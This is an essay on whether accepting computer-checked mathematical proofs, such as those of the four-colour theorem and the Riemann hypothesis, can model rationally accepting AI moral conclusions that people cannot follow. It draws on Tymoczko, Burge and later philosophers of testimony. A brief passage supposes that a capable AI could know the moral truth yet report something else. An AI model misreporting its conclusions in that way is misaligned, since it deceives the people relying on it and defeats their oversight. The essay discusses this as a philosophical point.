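# Computer-generated proofs as a model for accepting AI moral conclusions

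## The argument from computer proofs to AI moral conclusions

A computer-generated proof is a mathematical proof written entirely or mostly by a program. Some are so long that nobody has read them through, but mathematicians accept the theorems because other programs have checked every step. AI systems also answer moral questions, and systems much more capable than people may one day reach moral conclusions on grounds that people cannot follow. The argument by analogy is that since it can be rational to accept a theorem without following its proof, it could be rational to accept an AI's moral conclusion without following its grounds.

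The most famous mathematical example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with the AI model Claude, and it is 17 million lines of code long. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the software and mathematical library behind the proof, issued a statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They expressed "full confidence" in the proof and looked forward to work that would explain its ideas. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), said more bluntly that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

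The moral case is still hypothetical. Suppose an AI with a long record of answering hard questions correctly reports that farming insects for food is morally worse than any current war. When people ask why, it produces an argument of several million steps, many of them using concepts that no human language has words for. Philosophers check the opening steps, find no mistake, and give up on the rest. They have a conclusion but almost no grasp of what supports it, and mathematicians are in at least superficially the same position with the Riemann hypothesis.

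In steps, the analogy runs as follows:

1. People rationally accept some theorems whose proofs no human can follow.
2. What makes this rational does not include a human's following the proof.
3. An AI's moral conclusion could meet the same conditions, or good substitutes for them.
4. So people could rationally accept an AI's moral conclusion that no human can follow.

Following a proof here means reading it through and seeing for oneself that each step holds. Philosophers call a proof surveyable if a competent person can follow it in this way. Because the last two lines are worded with "could", the argument does not imply that anyone should believe what present chatbots say about ethics.

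### Proof, knowledge and understanding

An axiom is a statement that mathematicians adopt as a starting point without proving it, for instance that every whole number is followed by another. An informal proof, the kind in journals and textbooks, derives a new theorem from axioms and earlier theorems. It is written in ordinary language mixed with symbols, and it relies on trained readers to fill the gaps. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) points out that such proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. The usual explanation of why they still work is that someone could, in principle, turn each of them into a formal proof. A formal proof uses an exact language in which every step applies a stated rule, so a program can check it without understanding its subject. The Riemann proof is a formal proof written in the language of Lean, a proof assistant,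 which is software for writing and checking formal proofs.

A checker tests something close to what logicians call validity. An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are all true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. For example, the argument "every prime number greater than 2 is odd; 91 is a prime number greater than 2; so 91 is odd" is valid and has a true conclusion, but it is unsound because 91 is not prime (it is 7 times 13). The same argument about 97 is sound, because 97 is prime.

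A moral argument can have the same form. It is wrong to cause an animal severe pain for a slight pleasure; boiling a lobster alive causes it severe pain for a slight pleasure; so boiling a lobster alive is wrong. The conclusion follows from the premises, and a program could confirm that it does. The argument is sound only if the premises are also true. Zoologists can investigate whether lobsters feel pain, but no experiment settles the general premise about cruelty, and it does not follow from moral axioms that everyone shares. By contrast, the claim that 97 is prime follows from axioms that almost no mathematician disputes.

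The two lobster premises also call for different kinds of knowledge. Knowledge is empirical when it rests on observation or experiment, like the knowledge that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. It is a priori when it rests on reasoning alone, as when someone works out by division that 97 is prime. Philosophers have long classed mathematics as a priori, and many class basic moral principles the same way. They disagree about whether someone who learns a theorem by reading "no errors" on a screen knows it a priori, since this looks rather like consulting an instrument.

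It also looks rather like taking someone's word. Philosophers use "testimony" for any case of believing something because another person says so, and most of what anyone knows about history or medicine comes that way. De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians prize proof because it gives them a different kind of reason, one that a doubter can in principle check alone, without trusting anyone. A doubter cannot check 17 million lines by reading them. But unlike the philosophers in the insect case, who have nothing to run, a doubter with enough computing power can run the check again, as dozens of people did within a day of the Riemann release.

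Finally, a person can know that something is true without understanding why. A driver whose mechanic says the alternator has failed knows that it failed, but the mechanic also understands why, and so can tell what would have prevented it and what will fail next. Mathematicians are in the driver's position with the Riemann hypothesis. Not understanding why may matter more in ethics, where people want to apply a judgment to new cases. Someone who knows that insect farming is gravely wrong, but not why, cannot tell whether the same is true of producing silk or honey.

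### What would defeat the premises about mathematics

Premise 1 is false if people lack good grounds for believing the theorems in question. To show that, a sceptic would have to identify a serious possibility of error that the checks leave open. The checking software might have a fault, or the sentence that the program proved might differ from the theorem people care about. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities addressed both worries by running several checkers, some written independently by outsiders, and comparing the proved sentence with a statement that experts had already vetted. A sceptic therefore has little basis for doubting this theorem.

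De Toffoli and Duede object instead that the word "proof" should be reserved for something intelligible and shareable that gives people insight, which the AI's output does not yet do. Even if we accept their definition, we can still have excellent reason to believe the theorem, so premise 1 needs only a small rewording. Their objection is more serious for premise 2. They hold that intelligibility has historically been part of how a proof justifies belief, and anyone who thinks it still is must conclude that following the proof is indispensable.

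Mathematicians declared themselves certain within a day, without an explanation, which is a difficulty for the view that confidence must wait for one. Rubinstein's (2026) 265-page draft guide for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, still takes the main inequality as unproved. If confidence required that kind of work to be finished, mathematicians could not yet be confident.

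Even so, people understood a good deal in the Riemann case. Specialists read the formal statement and agreed that it matches what number theorists mean by the hypothesis. The programmers who wrote the checkers know what their programs do with each line, though nobody could check every line by hand. None of this amounts to following the proof, so premise 2 stands as worded. But accepting a conclusion seems to be rational only if people understand both the question and the method of checking. In the insect case, people understand the question fairly well, but there is no method of checking for them to understand.

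### Whether an AI's moral conclusion could qualify

The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, which requires that an AI be good at ethics and that people have some way of telling that it is.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made an early argument that an AI could be good at ethics. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and argued that "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit" such an intellect could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking. His reasoning was that if ethical questions have correct answers, and one reaches them by reasoning and weighing evidence, then whoever does this best will answer them most accurately. He also suggested that people unsure how to value some outcome could ask the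 superintelligence to estimate how they would have valued it after very long and careful thought, with better memories and more intelligence.

This claim is conditional, and the paper does not argue that its condition holds. The claim also does not imply that a superintelligence would use its moral insight well. Bostrom insisted that the designers would still have to give it good motivations, since a superb reasoner might care only about making paperclips. The orthogonality thesis generalises this point by holding that intelligence and final goals are independent. Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, sets the thesis against the hope that a superintelligence would recognise that killing everyone is wrong and so refrain. The analogy with computer proofs has a problem even if the AI kills no one, because an AI could know the moral truth and have some reason to report something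 else, whereas a proof checker has no such reason.

Whether the condition in Bostrom's claim holds depends on what moral claims are. Moral realists believe they describe facts that are independent of what anyone thinks. Constructivists believe moral truths are what people would settle on if they reasoned in the right way or from the right standpoint. Expressivists believe a moral claim expresses an attitude or commitment, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact.

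Under realism, there are moral facts for an AI to be right about, but there is no assurance that it has any access to them. Access may be easier under constructivism. *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, argues that if moral facts are facts about what people would value under ideal conditions, an AI should find them easier to discover because they are verifiable. That seems too quick, since nobody can put humanity under ideal conditions and observe what people would value.

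The comparison with theorems fits expressivism least well. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) suggests that under non-cognitivism, the family of views that includes expressivism, a superintelligence explaining its decisions may present its moral claims as policies, commitments or directives rather than as true or false. Accepting one of those would be more like joining a cause than believing a theorem. Many expressivists think they can still make sense of moral error and improvement, and if they can, part of the comparison still holds. What could count as checking a moral conclusion differs among these meta-ethical views.

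Bostrom later took the uncertainty into account. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) quotes his proposal for a superintelligence that does whatever is morally right, unless it thinks it probable enough that there are no suitable moral truths. In that case, it would carry out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, or shut down. The essay is sceptical of the whole approach. It argues that human answers to the question of how to live keep changing as people learn to live together, and it points to an old tradition of doubting that moral rightness means much apart from the kind of creatures people are.

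Even if moral questions have answers and some AI has found them, people still need grounds for thinking so. In mathematics, a proof checker supplies those grounds. Bentham's Bulldog credits the most direct proposal for a substitute to the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train a number of superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, with some giving more weight to intuitions and others to simplicity, for example. They would then test the AIs in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, where people can verify the answers. The AIs that did best would be asked the moral questions, and people would trust their answers.

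Bentham's Bulldog concedes that this might fail. The habits that work in forecasting may be wrong for ethics, and good reasoning from bad starting intuitions may only make an AI's errors consistent. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that AIs could, in principle, answer the important moral questions correctly, and that they would probably at least come closer to the right answers than humans do.

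The proposal deserves to be taken seriously, but a track record shows only that a source has been right about other things, whereas mathematicians have a checker that examines the proof in question. The mathematical counterpart of Shulman's plan would be to believe the Riemann hypothesis without a checked proof, because the AI asserting it had been right about earlier theorems, and that is not what happened in November. So if the proposal makes premise 3 true, it does so because the premise includes the phrase "or good substitutes", and the example of computer proofs supports the premise less than it first appears to.

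### From the premises to the conclusion

Someone could grant all three premises and still resist the conclusion by holding that moral belief has a requirement that mathematical belief lacks. Perhaps a person ought to see for herself why an act is wrong. Much of the worry about relying on AI in ethics takes this form. Tsai and Ku (2024), in *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it*, start from the concern that AI will erode phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, and ask why people should not simply defer to a superintelligence. They propose a compromise, which they call epistemic heed, in which people should exercise their own reason as much as possible while heeding the superintelligence's output whenever possible.

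Landes, Francis and Everett draw a related distinction in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, which reports three studies of how people revise their moral judgments after advice from language models. A person may change their mind because the model's reasons are convincing, which can help them grow morally and intellectually, or because they defer to the model, which can prevent or even reverse that growth. As the title indicates, people already defer to some extent, but this leaves open whether it is rational to do so.

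In the insect case, people can accept the AI's conclusion only by deferring to it. There may be reasons for the conclusion, but no one can be convinced by reasons that no one can understand. People exercising epistemic heed also have the least to go on in this case. They can still compare the conclusion with their other moral beliefs and see how badly it fits, but they should expect a bad fit whether the conclusion is a moral discovery or a mistake.

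## The four-colour theorem and whether a proof must be readable

The four-colour theorem was the first major theorem to be proved with a computer. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Each country must be in one piece, and two countries are neighbours only if they share a stretch of border, not just a point. In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours were enough for a map of the counties of England he was colouring, and asked whether the same was true of every map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced their proof in 1976. No one has ever read all of it, and the argument over whether it was really a proof has tested premise 1 for longer than any other case.

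### How the 1976 proof works

Appel and Haken argued by contradiction. If some maps need five colours, one of them has the fewest countries, and four colours are enough for any map with fewer countries than that. They proved that no such smallest map exists. Wilson explains in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (2016) that it is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at every point where borders join.

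A configuration is a small cluster of adjacent countries. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map of this kind contains at least one of them. A configuration is reducible if any four-colouring of the rest of the map extends to the configuration, perhaps after swapping some colours. The smallest map that needs five colours cannot contain a reducible configuration. If it did, we could remove the configuration, four-colour the smaller map that remains, and extend that colouring to the original map, which would then need only four colours. So to prove the theorem it is enough to find an unavoidable set whose members are all reducible.

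A country with three neighbours is reducible, because the neighbours use at most three colours and leave one free. A country with four neighbours can be shown to be reducible by swapping colours. Every map contains a country with at most five neighbours, so the theorem would follow if a country with five were reducible too. Alfred Kempe argued in 1879 that it is, but his argument turned out to be wrong, and later mathematicians had to use larger configurations in place of the single country with five neighbours.

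Appel and Haken used Heinrich Heesch's method of discharging to show that a set of configurations is unavoidable. The method assigns each country with *k* sides a charge of 6 − *k*. A formula of Euler's implies that the charges on the whole map add up to 12. Fixed rules then move charge between countries without changing the total. If the rules would leave every country with zero or less on any map that contains none of the configurations in the set, then no such map exists, because its charges would still have to add up to 12.

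Wilson illustrates the method with a set that Paul Wernicke found in 1904. It consists of countries with two, three or four sides, pairs of adjacent pentagons, and pentagons next to hexagons. In a map with none of these, every pentagon borders only countries with seven or more sides. Each pentagon starts with a charge of 1 and transfers a fifth of it to each neighbour, leaving zero. Hexagons start with zero and stay at zero. A seven-sided country starts with −1, so it could become positive only if it bordered at least six pentagons. Two of those would be adjacent, which the assumption rules out. Larger countries start lower and also stay negative.

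Wernicke's set needs one rule for moving charge, but Appel and Haken needed 487. They worked through about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand to see what the rules did. The computer checked reducibility. A person can do this for the Birkhoff diamond, a cluster of four pentagons. The six countries around it can be coloured in 31 essentially different ways. Sixteen of these extend directly to the diamond, and the other 15 do so after colour swaps. But a ring of 14 countries, the largest that Appel and Haken allowed, has 199,291 such colourings. They estimated that someone working a 40-hour week would need about five years to check the computer's output for one of the harder configurations.

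Sources disagree about how many configurations there were, mostly because Appel and Haken kept shortening the list. Wilson reports that their 1976 preprint had 1,936. Removing repeats and configurations that contained others on the list left 1,482 in the version published in 1977, and they later reduced the list to 1,405. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, give 1,834, and Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, gives 1,476. Both numbers fall between Wilson's, so they probably come from intermediate versions. The differences do not affect the theorem, since any one complete list is enough. The computer had to check that each configuration was reducible. Duede and Davey instead describe it as checking that each is four-colourable, which would be easy and would prove very little.

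The machine time was about 1,200 hours, or 50 days, spread over several computers.

### How mathematicians received it

Haken presented the proof at a meeting in Toronto in August 1976. Donald Albers, who reported on the meeting, had expected a great ovation but heard polite applause. He found many mathematicians uneasy about the computer's role, and some seemed to hope that the printouts contained an error. One head of department refused to let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He thought they had solved the problem by "a totally inappropriate means", and that no first-rate mathematician would now bother to look for a decent proof.

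Some of the disappointment came from the proof's failure to explain why the theorem is true. The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that the answer looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence", because the proof gives no reason why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations should exist. Someone can agree with this complaint and still be certain of the theorem.

Other mathematicians doubted that the proof was correct, and some experts came to worry more about the part done by hand than the part done by computer. In a 1986 passage that Thomas quotes, Appel and Haken wrote that a reader faced 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 further diagrams, and 400 pages of microfiche with thousands of individual verifications. They admitted that few mathematicians had read the papers in any detail. The most thorough attempt that Thomas knew of was by Ulrich Schmidt, a German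 student who verified about 40% of the unavoidability part in the year he had for his master's thesis. Schmidt found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to correct, and Wilson thinks this probably started the rumours of a major error that spread in the early 1980s.

In *The Four-Colour Theorem*, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997) wrote that dependence on a computer "may be a necessary evil". They found the hand-checked part "more disturbing" because, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of it.

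Before Appel and Haken announced their proof, Appel's daughter Laurel went through 700 pages of working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typos. She corrected all but 50 herself, and the rest took five days to fix. Haken found this reassuring, because if one configuration turned out not to be reducible, others could take its place. An earlier attempt depended on a single configuration. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto showed that the theorem would follow if that configuration was reducible in a certain way. Heesch had listed it as reducible in that way, and rumours of a proof spread, but a 26-hour computer run showed that it was not. Appel and Haken's proof was certainly less fragile, but the ease of repairing known mistakes is only weak evidence that there are no serious unknown ones, especially if few people are looking.

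### Tymoczko's argument and his first critics

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepts the theorem has to change what they mean by "proof". His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Proofs are convincing, surveyable and formalisable (mathematicians could in principle turn them into formal proofs).
2. Appel and Haken's proof is not surveyable, because nobody can go through the computer's work on reducibility.
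3. So people who believe the theorem are relying on something else, namely that carefully written computer programs reliably produce true results.
4. The reliability of computers is an empirical matter, like the reliability of a thermometer.
5. So people know the theorem empirically, and it has no proof in the traditional sense.

The idea of surveyability is older than the computer proof. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, traces it to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought a proof must have a form that people can recognise and reproduce, though it need not be short or easy. Anyone can rerun Appel and Haken's calculations, which is reproduction of a sort, but no one can read them from beginning to end.

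Tymoczko thought that mathematicians know the theorem, and asked what kind of knowledge they have. His argument, if anything, supports premise 1, since he describes people who rationally believe a theorem on evidence about machines. But it also suggests that this evidence is of a weaker kind than mathematicians are used to.

Paul Teller rejected Tymoczko's first premise. He held that people need surveyability to verify that they have a proof, but that it is not part of what makes something a proof. If so, a new method of checking changes how mathematicians work but not the concept of proof. This seems right to me as a point about the word "proof", since a correct argument does not become incorrect when someone adds more cases than a person can read. But someone deciding whether to believe the theorem needs to know whether the new method of checking is good enough, and Teller's point does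 not settle that.

Ted Swart, who had come close to proving the theorem, thought computers were better for long routine work. "Human beings get tired, and their attention wanders", he wrote, whereas computers do not tire. So the third premise is also true of people. Anyone who accepts a long case analysis done by hand relies on the care of whoever did it, and in Appel and Haken's proof, experts later found the hand-checked cases hardest to trust.

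Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker went further and argued that much of traditional mathematics already rests on evidence that Tymoczko would have to call empirical. Suppose that a mathematician multiplies two ten-digit numbers in the middle of a proof. She believes the answer partly because her method is sound and partly because she thinks she made no slip, and whether she made a slip is a fact about what happened at her desk. If this is enough to make knowledge empirical, the four-colour theorem was nothing new. Tymoczko could answer that a reader can redo the multiplication but cannot redo 1,200 hours of computing. That is true, but it makes the difference one of labour, and people had been writing very laborious proofs for some time. (Tyler Burge later made a more radical objection, which was that mathematicians need no premise about the computer's reliability in the first place.)

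### Very long proofs by people

The usual example is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its proof fills more than 10,000 pages in hundreds of articles by about a hundred mathematicians. Daniel Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but one large case had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled in 2004 with more than 1,000 further pages. Mathematicians use the classification routinely, though probably no one person has read the whole proof.

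In 1968 Oystein Ore and Joel Stemple showed that four colours are enough for every map with up to 40 countries. Their proof had too many special cases to publish in full, so they deposited the full details in the mathematics library at Yale.

If a proof is surveyable only when one person can read all of it, the classification probably fails, and mathematicians would have to stop calling it a theorem, which they show no sign of wanting to do. A weaker test requires only that some competent person has read each part. The classification passes this test, and in Appel and Haken's proof only the computer's calculations fail it. But a mathematician who relies on the classification is then trusting many other readers, and the gap of some twenty years shows that such trust can be mistaken. Surveyability was supposed to let each mathematician see for herself that a theorem is true, and the weaker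 kind does not do this.

A step that no one has read still differs from one that someone has. But a person could check any single step in the four-colour calculations; there are just too many for people to check them all. In the insect argument from the previous section, however, many steps use concepts that people lack, so nobody could check even one of those.

### The proofs of 1997 and 2005

In 1993 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas set out to convince themselves that the theorem was true. They tried to read Appel and Haken's proof but soon gave up. Checking reducibility would have meant entering about 1,400 graphs into a computer by hand, and another part of the proof was more controversial. They decided it would be easier, and more fun, to make up their own proof along the same lines, which took a year.

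The proof by Robertson and colleagues has 633 configurations and 32 rules for moving charge, and it uses the computer more than the old proof did. They wrote out the longest part of the unavoidability argument, about 13,000 lines, in a form that a program could check. They noted that a person could check any line, but that the whole was "not 'really' checkable by hand". On a 1990s workstation, the reducibility check took about three hours and the unavoidability check about 20 minutes. They published the programs and data so that doubters could run them or, better, write their own programs. They also saw that the configurations in the computer's file might not match the drawings that readers saw in the appendix. They therefore had the program check a property that readers would otherwise have verified from the drawings.

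Many critics in 1976 had hoped for the opposite, but this answered the complaint that experts took most seriously. Anyone could now check in an afternoon the part that nobody had independently checked before, and Thomas reports that others had independently verified the whole proof, including the computer part. In a *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), the computer scientist John McCarthy had already argued that a more convincing proof would have to use the computer more. He wanted a single run of a program and a proof that if the program outputs yes, the theorem is true.

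Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, came close to this in 2005. He explains in *Formal Proof* that rerunning a program is weak evidence because it cannot reveal the most common cause of computer error, a mistake by the programmer. A program that tests the wrong thing will do so on every run. In 2000 he and his collaborators set out to prove formally that part of the 1997 code was correct. They succeeded, but then had to ask whether they had correctly specified what the code was supposed to do. The only way they saw to settle this was to formalise the entire proof, including the parts originally written in ordinary prose.

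They used the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. They wrote a program that tests whether a configuration is reducible, and gave a general proof that its positive results are always correct. They could then run it on all 633 configurations. The 137 largest each involve about 20 million cases. Wilson dates the complete proof to September 2004 and puts its length at about 60,000 lines.

A person who accepts the theorem on this basis has to trust Coq and agree that Gonthier's definitions of "map" and "four-colourable", which a mathematician can read, are the right ones. She no longer has to trust the 1997 programs or anyone's reading of the diagrams. Having to spell out every step also led Gonthier's team to an unexpected insight, a new way of defining which maps can lie flat on a plane. He thought this might be the most promising thing about formal proof.

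None of this made the proof readable, and a readable proof by the same method is unlikely. E. F. Moore constructed a map showing that any unavoidable set of reducible configurations must include one with a ring of at least 12 countries, and a ring of 12 has 22,144 colourings. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (Steinberger, 2009) uses only the simplest kind of reducibility and requires 2,822 configurations. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reported another proof in September, but in November Smithsonian Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Has Haunted Mathematicians for Decades* (2026) still described a short proof as elusive.

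So premise 1 is true of the four-colour theorem, though the case for it was weaker in 1976 than it is now. It was reasonable to withhold acceptance at first, because hardly anyone had checked the hand-made part. By 2005 there was little reason left for caution, since there was a simpler proof, other people had verified it with their own programs, and Gonthier had formalised all of it. But mathematicians could always follow the strategy of the proof and knew exactly what the computer was checking. The theorem therefore shows that people can rationally accept a proof with an unread part when they understand what that part is for. It is weaker evidence about proofs whose overall plan nobody understands.

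## Whether a computer's result is known by reason, by testimony or by experiment

The philosopher Tyler Burge published an objection to Tymoczko in 1998. He thought Appel and Haken could rely on their computer much as they relied on their own memories, without any empirical premise about its reliability, and so knew the four-colour theorem a priori. His view grew out of earlier work on why people may believe what others tell them, so it bears on AI systems that make claims as well as on computers that calculate.

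### The right to believe what one is told

Suppose you ask a stranger where she grew up, and she says Spokane. You have no evidence about whether she is honest. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, uses this example to introduce an old disagreement. Reductionists, who follow David Hume, think you should suspend belief until you have independent evidence that she is sincere and competent. Followers of Thomas Reid think you may believe her unless you have reason to doubt her. Burge sided with Reid in 1993. According to his acceptance principle, you are entitled to accept a proposition that you understand and that a source presents as true, unless you have stronger reasons not to.

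Burge uses "entitled" in a technical sense. For him, a belief is justified when the believer has reasons that support it, whereas an entitlement is a right to believe that does not depend on having reasons. A small child who sees a ball is entitled to believe that it is there, even though she could not explain why eyesight should be trusted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains that the belief must come from a competence that is working properly and is reliable in the right kind of environment. An absence of doubt is therefore not enough, but the believer does not have to know that the competence is reliable.

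Burge thought he could support the acceptance principle by reflection alone:

1. Intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source, because producing it takes beliefs, intentions and the use of reasons.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth, because being rational involves forming beliefs reliably and correcting one's mistakes.
3. So intelligible speech is a sign of truth.

These signs can mislead, most obviously because lying is sometimes rational. Burge replied that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests. A clever liar therefore falls short of full rationality, and a listener may presume that a speaker is fully rational. Graham doubts that this is enough, because things can have functions they rarely fulfil. Hardly any sperm, for example, fertilise an egg. If he is right, the acceptance principle may still be true, but only because of how human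 social life happens to work, and it might then fail for a source outside that life.

People also learn mathematics from what others say. Most people who know Pythagoras's theorem first believed it because a teacher told them. *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (Graham 2018) gives an example in which Sally knows by reasoning that 65,537 is prime and tells Rick, who believes her. Burge's 1993 view implies that Rick then knows it a priori without having seen a proof. But he knows it only because Sally, or someone further back in the chain, does. If she had made a lucky guess, Rick would still have been entitled to believe her, but he would not have known that the number is prime.

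### Memory, thermometers and the opaque genius

Duede and Davey, who defend Burge, explain his comparison with memory with an everyday example from mathematics. Halfway through a proof, a mathematician wonders whether she has already proved a certain lemma, a minor result needed for the main one. She remembers proving it that morning and carries on. It is an empirical fact that she proved it, and another that she remembers doing so. If she had to reason "I remember proving it, and my memory is usually right", her theorem would depend on an empirical premise about her brain, and so would nearly every theorem with a long proof.

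Burge thought this misdescribes what she does. Her memory supplies the lemma, and she infers the theorem from it. She relies on her memory without using any premise about it, which is why published proofs do not discuss the author's memory. Burge called memory used in this way "purely preservative". Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* quotes his definition, which says that such a process "adds no force to a justification or entitlement". It keeps the lemma available with whatever support the original proof gave it. The mathematician may be misremembering, and if she learns that she had a high fever that morning, she should check the lemma again. But Burge, who used "warrant" for whatever gives someone a right to believe something, held that empirical evidence can take away an a priori warrant without having been part of it.

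He called memory a resource for reason, and he counted eyesight as another when someone uses it to read a proof. By contrast, someone who reads 12 degrees off a thermometer has learned something about the air that she could not have worked out by thinking.

Burge put Appel and Haken's computer in the same category as memory. It carried out reasoning that they could have done themselves, by a method they understood. At any moment they could in principle have said which configuration the computer was working on and what it was doing with that configuration. Duede and Davey call such a process mathematically transparent. Appel and Haken inferred the theorem from the mathematics the computer had done, just as the mathematician infers her theorem from the lemma. They would have had to withdraw the theorem if they had found the machine faulty, but they did not need the premise that it was working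 properly.

The comparison between computers and memory is weakest on testing. Duede and Davey concede that tests are necessary to establish that a computer can do people's reasoning for them, but they hold that once the tests are over, the transparent process alone is the ground for the theorem. But people don't have to test their memory before they may rely on it. If they may rely on a computer only after testing it, Tymoczko could say that this requirement is his own premise restated.

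Burge contrasted the computer with a mathematical genius whose explanations are so opaque that nobody really understands her reasoning. He thought Appel and Haken had an a priori warrant for believing their printouts, but that people have no such warrant for believing her. If her theorems keep turning out to be true, people have an inductive warrant, like the warrant for expecting a punctual train to be on time. Duede and Davey add that this inductive warrant does not amount to mathematical knowledge.

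This is hard to reconcile with what Burge said about people like Rick, who has not followed any proof either. Everyone may understand the genius's theorem and be baffled only by her explanation. The acceptance principle then seems to entitle them to believe her without checking her track record. Perhaps the difference is that other mathematicians could follow Sally's reasoning, whereas no expert can follow the genius's explanation, which is a reason to doubt that there is good reasoning behind it. If so, people need the track record to overcome that doubt.

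### Neural networks and proof checkers

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings, which an automatic procedure adjusts during training. This procedure is well understood, and students in a first course often write it themselves. Anyone with access to the trained network can print out its settings, but in general nobody can say what rule it follows to get from a question to an answer.

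Duede and Davey imagine mathematicians who train a network to recognise graphs that can be four-coloured. It classifies every test graph correctly, then identifies every graph on Appel and Haken's list as four-colourable. (The real proof requires the graphs to be reducible, but the example would work equally well with that property.) The mathematicians have strong inductive support for the theorem, but they do not have a priori knowledge of it. As with the opaque genius, they have no idea what procedure the network followed, so they cannot treat it as having done their reasoning for them.

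An opaque system can produce results that people can check. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, no three of which lie on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points until researchers used a language model to write and improve programs that search for cap sets. One of these programs found a cap set with 512 points. Nobody could follow how the model came up with the program, but mathematicians could verify the 512 points. Duede and Davey hold that the mathematicians then knew a priori that such a set exists.

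When a proof is too long for people to check, Duede and Davey would have a second program check it. They set these conditions:

- The network has to store the whole proof, written out as a sequence or tree of propositions.
- The checker has to verify that the proof starts from genuine axioms and that each step correctly applies a standard rule.
- The checker has to be transparent and work as a human checker would. Someone could then truly say, for instance, that it is now on inference 15,435 and is confirming that B follows from "A" and "if A then B".

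If the checker finds no errors, people know a priori that there is a correct proof, and so that the theorem is true, even if no human could understand how the network found the proof. They rely on the checker, so they do not have to trust the network. But if the network only outputs the claim that it has a proof and cannot produce the proof, they again have only inductive grounds for believing the theorem.

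The Riemann proof appears to meet these conditions, so if Duede and Davey are right, mathematicians know the Riemann hypothesis a priori without understanding why it is true. That would support the analogy's first two premises about as strongly as possible.

### Objections to Burge

Most of Burge's critics were writing about testimony, but their arguments also apply to computers. Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, compare Ben learning from Mary that it is three o'clock with Ben learning it from a clock. Either way, he perceives a conventional sign of the time and forms the belief at once, without consciously reasoning about the sign's reliability. If a clock is an instrument like a thermometer, Mary seems to be one too. Burge had said that the relation between words and what they are about involves a mind. Christensen and Kornblith reply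 that minds are part of the causal order, just as clocks are.

They also have a good test for whether perception supports a belief or only prompts it. If someone uses a diagram to see why Pythagoras's theorem is true, and later learns that she hallucinated the diagram, her belief is still justified because she still sees why the theorem is true. But if Ben believes there is a stop sign on the corner because Mary said so, and then learns that he hallucinated her saying it, he no longer has a reason to believe it. By this test, a computer's report is like Mary's. A mathematician who learned that she had hallucinated the words "no errors" would have no reason left to believe a theorem whose proof she could not follow.

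Christensen and Kornblith doubt that even memory is purely preservative. In their example, Sophie and Sam both remember that the Vikings reached North America before Columbus. Neither remembers how they learned it, and each would have forgotten it if it had not fitted their other beliefs about Vikings. Sophie got those beliefs from an excellent course, Sam from a crackpot's book that credits the Vikings with inventing the light bulb. Memory seems to justify only Sophie's belief, though neither of them consciously relies on anything else. If memory depends on background beliefs in this way, some remembered mathematics may rest partly on empirical beliefs. Even a good comparison between computers and memory could then fail to show that either provides a priori knowledge.

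Malmgren (2013), in *A Priori Testimony Revisited*, objects that people normally believe what they hear partly because they believe that someone said it. If Max tells you that Bettie likes chocolate cake, and someone asks how you know, you will say that Max told you. You learned that Max said it by hearing him, so part of your reason is empirical. To avoid this, Burge would have to say that your belief about what Max said causes your belief about the cake without being one of your reasons for it. Malmgren points out that in the standard examples of beliefs caused in that way, the belief isn't knowledge. The objection extends easily to computers, since a mathematician who was asked how she knew a result would say "the checker found no errors".

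By 2011, Burge had given up the claim that testimony can provide a priori knowledge. As Graham explains, Burge came to think that perceiving words reliably is part of the human ability to understand what others say, and so contributes to the warrant for believing them. Someone who misperceives a diagram may still grasp a proof, but a listener has to get the speaker's words right. Burge now called the warrant "barely empirical". The same reasoning seems to apply to a result on a screen, which the user has to read correctly and cannot confirm by her own understanding. Duede and Davey defend Burge's 1998 view without discussing his retraction of it. *Computers as a Source of A Posteriori Knowledge in Mathematics* (2016) also opposes the a priori view, in reply to Mark McEvoy, who had defended it for calculations that nobody can survey.

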